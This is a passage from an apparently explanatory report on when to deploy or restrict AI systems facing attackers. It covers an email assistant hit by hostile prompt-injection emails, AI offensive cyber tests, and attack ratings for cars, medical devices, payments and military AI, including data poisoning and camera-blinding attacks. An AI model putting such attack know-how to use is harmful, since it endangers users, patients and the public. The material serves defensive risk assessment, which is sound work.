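The result is weaker evidence about real companies because AISI's network had automated protection but no human defenders, and some Windows security features were off. A fault in the network's router also gave the models a better starting position than AISI had intended. Peter Haigh of the NCSC warned against reading the test as proof that AI can reliably break into any well-protected organisation. Even so, the NCSC's *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) concludes that AI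 progress "changes the risk calculus for all organisations".

Governments had warned of this change. In June, Fadilpašić (2026), in *'Act now': Five Eyes warns that AI models specialized for cyber attacks*, reported on a warning from the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. The alliance called for a response from whole organisations and society at large, not just from security staff.

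### What should reopen a decision

A deployer can list in advance the events that make it reconsider. For the email assistant, the list might look like this.

| Event | Example | First response | What to reassess |
|---|---|---|---|
| A new attack | Someone publishes a hostile email that gets past the assistant's filters | Switch off sending until a repair is ready | The attack success rate, with new adaptive tests |
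| A stolen credential | A criminal offers an administrator's password for sale | Cancel it and search the logs for copied data | Whether a thief already has the weights or users' documents |
| A more capable attacker tool | A new open-weight model finds flaws that earlier ones missed | Run it against the developer's own systems | The attackers' grades and the starting point for measuring uplift |
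| A new user group | A law firm wants to join the staff pilot | Keep the firm out until the review is over | Who would attack lawyers, and what a leak would cost |
| A new permission | The assistant could pay invoices as well as read them | Give the function to the red team first | The harm from one successful injection |

The developer decides when to add users and permissions, so it can finish the review before the change takes effect. It should consider all the changes since the last full review together. Letting the assistant read calendars, then invoices, then bank messages may look harmless at each step, but by the end an attacker could use a single hostile email to reach far more than the original tests covered.

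New attacks, stolen passwords and better tools appear without warning, so someone needs the authority to restrict the assistant before a committee meets. In the earlier example, hostile emails cost users $60,000 a month even though nine attacks in ten were caught. If a new attack raised the success rate from 0.3 to 3 percent, losses would rise to $600,000 a month, or about $20,000 a day, and users would lose about $280,000 during a two-week wait for a meeting.

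Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* reports that the NCSC now wants organisations to find and fix vulnerabilities in connected systems within hours instead of days. The agency also wants them to be able to isolate a compromised system while keeping critical services running. The assistant's developer could prepare for this by building a mode that turns off sending but still lets users search their files and write drafts.

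A new model version should reopen the decision too, even if the name stays the same. AISI tested two versions of Mythos Preview, and the newer one was the first model to complete both of the simulated networks the institute had at the time. A deployer that uses another company's model should ask for notice of updates, or at least repeat a short set of tests regularly to detect changes in behaviour.

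Some attacks go unnoticed, so the decision also needs an expiry date. With a doubling time of 4.7 months, a developer that reviewed its grades only once a year could be planning for tools far weaker than the ones attackers had. A review every three or four months would be more sensible for the public assistant. The staff pilot could go longer between reviews if it stays small, but its weights need to be reviewed as often as the public version's because the two share the same weights.

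A developer can use reviews to loosen restrictions as well as tighten them. A restriction may do more harm than good if defenders have installed the important repairs or attackers can already download an equally capable model. The developer should require evidence of one or the other before removing the restriction. A lack of known incidents is not enough, because the restriction may be preventing attacks or attacks may be going undetected.

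The foreign ministry should also reopen its decision when its own work becomes more interesting to a rival. An OC4 service that has shown little interest in routine correspondence might mount an OC5 operation in the weeks before a peace conference. The ministry knows the date of the conference long before the developer does, so its security office should be able to cut the assistant's access to the relevant files without asking the developer or explaining why.

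## Applying the method to cars, medical devices, payments and weapons

An online assistant's developer can switch off a dangerous function within minutes and release a fix the next day. A carmaker may need months to repair a flaw in vehicles already sold, and a surgeon can't easily replace an implant. How much a deployer has to prove before release therefore depends on how quickly it can correct a mistake, as well as on who attacks, how often, and how much harm each successful attack does.

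### Cars

Most car software failures are accidents. For example, dirt covers a camera, or a faded lane marking causes a steering error. Engineers deal with these under safety standards such as ISO 26262, which covers faults in a car's electronics, and ISO 21448, which covers hazards that arise even when every part works as designed. Neither standard mainly addresses deliberate attacks.

Protection against chance faults may not stop an attacker. Some car chips run each calculation on two processor cores and compare the results to detect a random fault in one core. Breier and Hou (2026), in *Automotive Hardware Attacks*, note that researchers have deliberately caused faults in such chips, including some with the industry's highest safety rating.

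The attacker may be the car's owner, who wants to turn back the odometer or remove a speed limiter. A workshop can keep the car for hours or days, while a thief may have only minutes. An analyst can buy the same part and study it in a laboratory for as long as she likes. Other attackers get in remotely through the car's software. Owners and thieves probably account for most attacks, and each successful attack usually affects one car. An attack that spread through a whole fleet would be much rarer and could kill many people.

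Carmakers deal with these attackers in a separate security process. The standard ISO/SAE 21434 describes how to carry it out, and *UN Regulation No. 155* (2025), from the UN's economic commission for Europe (UNECE), requires such a process before a new type of car can be approved. The manufacturer has to assess the risks, add proportionate protections and test them before approval. The approval authority checks the documents and tests a sample of the protections on a vehicle. It must refuse approval if the risk assessment or the testing is inadequate.

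The British Vehicle Certification Agency's *Cyber Security and Software Updating* describes this as an audit that involves interviews as well as documents, which makes it very different from conventional vehicle rules. The European Union has applied the regulation to new types of mass-produced car since July 2022 and to existing types since July 2024.

### Rating attacks on a camera and an update

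Under ISO/SAE 21434, engineers rate an attack's impact from negligible to severe and its feasibility from very low to high. They can then look up a risk value from 1 to 5 in a table. These are the standard's example values for the two highest impact levels.

| Impact | Very low feasibility | Low | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Major | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Severe | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |

The risk value can determine how an attack is tested. *Automating Function-Level TARA for Automotive Full-Lifecycle Security* (2025) recommends penetration tests for severe attacks of at least low feasibility, major attacks of at least medium feasibility and moderate attacks of high feasibility.

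Kühr, Hamad and colleagues (2024), in *SoK*, rated published attacks on the cameras of self-driving cars. One of the simplest attacks blinds the camera with a strong light. The attacker needs only standard equipment, little skill and no knowledge of the car's software, and can do it from several metres away. They rated its impact major and its feasibility high, which gives a risk value of 4. Many attacks with stickers or printed images could do as much damage but received only a 1 or 2, mostly because the attacker needs specialised equipment or knowledge of how the vision model works internally.

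Kühr and colleagues calculated these values with a formula instead of the table. They numbered each rating from 1 to 4, multiplied impact by feasibility, divided by 16 (the highest possible product) and multiplied the result by 5. For the blinding attack, 3 × 4 / 16 × 5 is 3.75, which rounds to 4. The formula is slightly more lenient on severe attacks of very low feasibility. It gives them 1.25, which rounds to 1, whereas the standard's example table gives them a 2.

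A sticker's low rating can also change quickly. If the carmaker uses a published vision model, or somebody extracts the software from a scrapped car, the attacker no longer has to guess how the model works. The blinding attack doesn't require that knowledge, but safety engineers already have some protection against it because low sun has a similar effect. Kühr and colleagues showed that a camera technique for scenes with both very bright and very dark areas can reduce the damage. Unlike sun glare, though, an attack can be timed for the worst moment.

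Breier and Hou's example of an attack on a software update shows how much a rating can depend on assumptions about the attacker. Before installing an update, a car's computer checks that the update comes from the manufacturer. An attacker can use an electromagnetic pulse to disturb the chip during this check and make it accept a fake update. The table applies the standard's points for time, skill, knowledge, access and equipment, and assumes a major impact and a chip without special protection.

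| Attacker | Points | Feasibility | Risk value |
|---|---|---|---|
| The first person to develop the attack, working on her own unit | 27 | Very low | 1 |
| A stranger who follows a published method and has to remove and replace the part unnoticed | 21 | Low | 2 |
| A workshop that follows the published method | 15 | Medium | 3 |
| An owner who follows the published method | 11 | High | 4 |

The chip is the same in every row. Publication makes the largest difference, because the first attacker may need up to six months to find the right position and timing for the pulse, while a follower needs at most a week. The equipment costs a few hundred dollars. Under two other rating methods that the standard gives as examples, the attack would be rated very low in all four cases, only because it requires physical access.

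An optimistic rating can also reduce the testing an attack receives. UNECE tells authorities to concentrate their samples on risks assessed as high, and the manufacturer makes that assessment. If the manufacturer rates the update attack for the first attacker, it may skip the penetration test, and the authority is then less likely to check the protection against that attack.

Breier and Hou would rate an attack as if the attacker already knew the method, unless there is evidence that each unit has to be attacked from scratch. This makes sense because cars can stay in service for well over a decade, which leaves plenty of time for someone to publish the method. They also give a chip no credit for resisting attack until the carmaker has evidence that it does. If the attack could cause major harm but only to one car, a summary of an independent or supplier evaluation may be enough. If the same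 attack could spread to other cars or defeat a check that other protections depend on, they want test results from hardware like that in the finished car.

Testing every part against every physical attack would cost too much, so the carmaker should first look for easier ways to attack the car. In seven of ten published attacks that Breier and Hou examined, the attackers used a mechanism for debugging, programming, starting up, diagnosing or updating the part. Only four of the attacks targeted a cryptographic calculation. Paying a laboratory to measure how well a chip hides its key achieves little if a mechanic can read the key through an open port. Giving each car its own key also limits the harm, because a thief who extracts one can't use it on other cars.

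These rules can delay a car's launch, since the manufacturer can't get approval without the assessment and tests. They also apply after sale. The manufacturer's certificate for its security process lasts at most three years, and the manufacturer must report at least once a year on new attacks and whether its protections still work. It must fix serious weaknesses within a "reasonable timeframe", which leaves a lot of room for argument. The update channel allows quick repairs without a garage visit, but attackers can target it too. The regulation's list of threats includes fake updates, stolen signing keys and attacks that stop genuine updates from reaching cars.

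### Medical devices

The most likely attackers of a hospital are criminals who lock its computers and demand payment. They usually target the whole network rather than a particular pump or scanner, but a device with outdated software can let them in. Treatment may stop if the device goes down with the network. An attack on one patient's implant would be much rarer but could be fatal. If a hospital uses AI to read scans, errors are more likely to come from a type of scanner the AI wasn't trained on than from a criminal altering images. Clinical trials of accuracy therefore matter most for ordinary use, but they don't test security.

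In the United States, section 524B of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act has since March 2023 required a separate security case for medical devices that contain software, can connect to the internet and could be vulnerable to cyberattack. Before selling one, the manufacturer must give the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) a plan for finding and fixing weaknesses after sale, including a way for outsiders to report them. It must also list the device's software components, so that hospitals can tell which devices are affected when someone finds a flaw in a common component. Its development processes must provide reasonable assurance that the device is secure. The FDA can reject an application that lacks this material, so a manufacturer that leaves security until the end may miss its launch date.

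In its June 2025 guidance, the FDA asks for a threat model and the results of security tests, including penetration tests. It recommends rating a weakness by how easily an attacker could exploit it, because past incidents don't give a reliable probability of future attacks.

Section 524B also requires manufacturers to supply patches after sale, on a regular schedule for known weaknesses that pose an unacceptable risk and as soon as possible for critical ones. The FDA generally doesn't review changes made only to strengthen security, but a patch that affects how the device treats or diagnoses patients may need a new review. Much of the delay comes from testing and installation. The manufacturer has to check that the patch doesn't disturb treatment, and the hospital has to find every affected device and take it out of use for a while. Some devices also last longer than the operating systems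 they run on.

A 2017 pacemaker recall shows why a security patch may not be an obvious improvement. The FDA approved new software for about 465,000 Abbott pacemakers in the United States after researchers found that someone nearby could send them unauthorised commands. Patients had to visit a clinic for the update, which took about three minutes. Based on earlier updates, the FDA reported a 0.003 percent chance that the update would make a pacemaker stop working completely. At that rate, updating every patient's pacemaker would disable about 14 of them, though in a clinic where staff could respond. No attacker was known to have harmed a patient. The FDA advised patients to discuss the update with their doctors. A failed update would be more dangerous for a patient who depended entirely on the pacemaker than for one who rarely needed it.

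AI devices add another difficulty because their makers may want to retrain them as they collect more data. The FDA lets a manufacturer submit a change plan with its original application, describing the changes it intends to make and how it will test them. After approval, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application. This could shorten the wait for a better model, but it doesn't help much with an unforeseen attack if the repair falls outside the plan.

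Before selling a device, its maker therefore has good reason to limit what an attacker can reach. An infusion pump can have a maximum dose set in hardware, for example, and an image-reading program can leave the original scan unchanged for a doctor to examine. These measures still work while a hospital waits for a patch.

### Payments

Payment fraud is much more frequent, and each successful attempt usually does much less harm. UK Finance, a trade association for British banks, counted about 3.3 million cases in 2024, with losses of £1.17 billion. The average loss was about £350 a case, although some victims lose their savings. Attackers range from people with one stolen card number to organised gangs, and they can change tactics the same day a bank starts to block them.

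A fraud-detection model scores each payment while the customer waits. The bank lets most payments through, blocks the most suspicious and asks for further proof when it isn't sure. Fraudsters learn from these decisions. They may try stolen cards on small purchases to see which ones work, then vary the amount, the shop or the time of day. The bank can slow them down by limiting repeated attempts and keeping the scores secret, but it can't hide whether a payment went through.

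An invented example shows the cost of waiting for a sturdier model. Fraudsters attempt to steal £1 million a week from a bank's customers, and the bank's existing system stops 40 percent of this. The bank could deploy a simple model now that stops 70 percent in its first week and 2 percentage points less each week as fraudsters adapt. Retraining it every four weeks would restore it to 70 percent, so it would stop 67 percent on average. Alternatively, the bank could spend 24 weeks building a model that starts at 80 percent and loses half a percentage point a week.

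| | Simple model, retrained every four weeks | Sturdier model after 24 weeks |
|---|---|---|
| Losses in weeks 1 to 24 | £7.9 million | £14.4 million, under the old system |
| Losses in weeks 25 to 48 | £7.9 million | £6.2 million |
| Total | £15.8 million | £20.6 million |

Waiting for the sturdier model costs the bank an extra £4.7 million over the 48 weeks, although that model is better on the day it arrives. Even if it never got worse, it would need about 50 weeks in use to make up for the losses during the wait. The bank would do best to deploy the simple model now while developing the sturdier one, which would reduce total losses to £14.1 million.

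This argument assumes that the bank can tell when a model is failing. Customers may take weeks to notice a fraudulent payment, and the bank often never learns whether a payment it blocked was legitimate. To find out, it can let through a small random sample of mildly suspicious payments, though this lets some fraud through. Before switching fully to a new model, the bank can run it alongside the old one without acting on its scores, then use it for a small share of payments while keeping the old model ready. These checks take days or weeks and catch many of the mistakes that would block thousands of honest customers.

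Security rules for payments mostly protect data and customers, and leave banks to decide when to replace a fraud-detection model. The card industry's PCI DSS standard requires most companies that handle card data to run penetration tests at least once a year and after significant changes. A yearly test can find a badly protected database, but it is far too infrequent to keep up with fraudsters' tactics. Since October 2024, British banks have had to reimburse most victims who are tricked into sending a domestic transfer, up to £85,000 per claim, which gives banks a reason to keep their models current.

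Some payments are hard to reverse, particularly instant transfers where a gang moves the money through several accounts within minutes. A bank can hold a large first payment to an unfamiliar account while it contacts the customer, without also delaying small purchases such as lunch.

### Weapons and military decision aids

A military system may go for years without a serious attack and then face a state that has prepared to attack it. That state can do so without breaking into a computer. It can camouflage vehicles and build decoys so that the system misinterprets a drone's camera images, or plant misleading examples where the developer will collect training data. It can also capture a drone and examine it. One successful attack may cause an air strike on the wrong target, or the same failure in hundreds of machines that share a model.

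The National Academies studied this problem for the US Air Force in 2023 and found the research poorly matched to real operations. Most studies assumed that attackers had free access to the model, which the committee considered unlikely for a protected military system. Researchers also tested attacks on standard datasets that couldn't reproduce battlefield conditions. Their defences were designed for known attacks and didn't work against new ones, and making a model harder to attack often made it less accurate. Researchers knew little about how attacks affected people working with AI. The committee also warned that ordinary attacks on software and networks might be a larger risk than attacks designed for AI.

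The committee's point about free access needs some qualification because, as it acknowledged, an attack developed on an accessible model may also work on a protected one. Capturing equipment can also give an opponent much better access. In *AI agents push battlefield autonomy closer to reality in military tests*, Jacobs describes a demonstration in California in which a system from the start-up Scout AI found and destroyed a truck without human intervention during the strike. A large model planned the mission, and smaller models with about 10 billion parameters each ran on the ground vehicle and its drones. If an opponent captured a similar vehicle intact, they could practise attacks on its models in private unless the hardware kept the weights secret.

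The committee recommended research into how much accuracy a force should give up for resistance to attack, including the option of having a person step in when a system is under attack. It also recommended "zero trust", under which a network keeps checking every user, device and program instead of trusting whatever is already inside. It suggested considering "battle reserve" models too, apparently ones that a force holds back so that an opponent can't study them in peacetime. Secrecy would help against an opponent who needs to practise attacking a model, but a model held in reserve also gets less testing in the field.

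Two years later, DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, announced a programme called SABER to develop a good way to test these systems as an enemy would (*Sharpening AI warfighting advantage on the battlefield*, 2025). Its manager, Nathaniel Bastian, said that no well-developed capability existed for assessing AI systems already deployed on the battlefield. DARPA added that researchers had tried the known attacks mostly under controlled conditions, so the risks in real operations "remain largely unknown".

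SABER's red teams are meant to combine attacks on the model with attacks on sensors, data links and the surroundings. According to SIGNAL Media's *DOD Agency Propelling the Evolution of AI Red Teaming*, the 24-month plan begins with four months of preparation. The teams then spend nine months on exercises with self-driving ground vehicles, improving their attack methods between rounds, and repeat the process with drones. Bastian wants thorough red-teaming before the Army deploys ground vehicles on a large scale. In February 2026, Military & Aerospace Electronics' *BAE Systems to help defend military artificial intelligence (AI) from data poisoning* reported a $3.9 million contract for BAE Systems to develop attack methods and tools for the programme.

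SABER focuses on what Bastian calls "classic machine learning", such as the programs that recognise objects and steer vehicles, because companies are already testing language models. Scout AI's system combines both kinds of model, so testing each part separately could miss an attack that starts with a misleading sign and ends with a bad order from the planning model.

Decision aids are already in use. CBS News' *AI warfare is here* (2026) describes an American-led exercise in Morocco in which staff used Palantir's Maven system to help choose a target. An officer said one decision took three minutes, compared with two or three hours five years earlier. A person approved the strike, but someone with three minutes has less chance to notice a decoy than someone with two hours. Speed also matters because a mobile target may leave before a slower decision is ready. A force could use the fast process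 when several independent sources confirm a target, and require a longer check when the only evidence comes from one sensor that the enemy might have deceived.

The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, issued in January 2023, requires its operational testing office to evaluate autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons under its oversight in realistic conditions, including "potential adversary action". This requirement can delay a weapon until testers have built decoys, jammed its communication links and examined how it fails. A decision aid that only recommends targets may fall outside the rule, although a recommendation based on deceptive inputs can lead to the same strike.

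### Comparing the four settings

| | Cars | Medical devices | Payments | Weapons and decision aids |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main attackers | Owners, thieves, criminals | Criminal gangs | Fraudsters and gangs | State forces and intelligence services |
| Frequency | Common against single cars, rare against fleets | Common against hospitals, rare against one patient | Constant | Rare in peacetime, intense in war |
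| Cost of one success | From a false odometer reading to many deaths | From delayed treatment to a death | Usually hundreds of pounds | Possibly many deaths or a lost battle |
| Tests before use | Risk assessment, tests by the maker and a sample by the authority | Clinical evidence, threat model, penetration tests | Trial on past and live payments | Red-teaming in realistic conditions |
| Main protection | Signed updates, separate keys, monitoring | Limits in the device, a component list, patches | Limits on attempts, holds on risky transfers | Protected data and hardware, several sensors, human approval |
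| Time to revise | Days to months | Weeks to years | Hours to weeks | Uncertain, and longer if the enemy can cut communications |
| Effect on release | No approval without a security case | The regulator can turn away an incomplete application | Release quickly and replace often | Hold back until strong tests support the intended use |

The times in the table are rough estimates, but their order explains much of the difference in practice. If a bank sees 1,000 attempts at one kind of fraud in a week and about half succeed, it can measure the success rate to within about 3 percentage points once customers have reported their losses. At £350 each, the successful attempts cost about £175,000. The bank can afford this, and it can use what it learns from the real attacks in its next model.

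A weapon's developer can't learn this way. If a serious attack comes once in ten years and the developer releases a new version every three months, it will release about 40 versions between attacks. Ten years without a serious attack would provide almost no evidence that any of them could withstand a state, and the first real evidence might be a lost battle. Red teams therefore have to attack the system beforehand, and the developer has to rely more on limits that hold even if the model is fooled.

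Updating a model quickly can give a hostile state a way to attack it. The National Academies describe a trade-off in retraining on data from the field, which helps a model adapt to new terrain but lets an opponent influence what it learns. Fraudsters can also try to corrupt a bank's training data, but the bank can check new models against confirmed cases and return to an old one. An army may not discover the corruption until the opponent chooses to exploit it.

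In *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, a preliminary mathematical paper, Nagaraj and Lee (2026) reach a similar conclusion. They prove that detection and reversal can't replace prevention if the harm is irreversible. They also show that adding more agents doesn't dilute a flaw in a model that all the agents share, which matters for a fleet of cars or drones as well. The proof assumes that no review can intercept the harmful action in time. Requiring approval from a person who can really stop a strike is a form of prevention, though it may fail if the person has three minutes to decide and sees only what the deceived system displays. The numbers in their mathematical model are illustrations, so a deployer can't use it to work out how much testing is enough.

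Even thorough red-teaming can't prove that a weapon is secure, and a military commander may have to use an imperfect system if the alternative is to lose. The strictest requirements should therefore apply to functions that could cause irreversible harm, such as choosing targets. An army can use a model to schedule truck repairs long before the model meets those requirements.

The same division exists within each industry. A bank can revise its card-fraud model every week, but it needs much stronger proof before it lets an AI agent move the bank's own reserves. A carmaker can correct a map faster than it should change the brakes. The fraud filters in the public version of the email assistant resemble card-fraud detection, because both face many small attacks and get quick feedback. Access to the ministry's cables is closer to the military case, because officials may never find out that a foreign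 service has read them.
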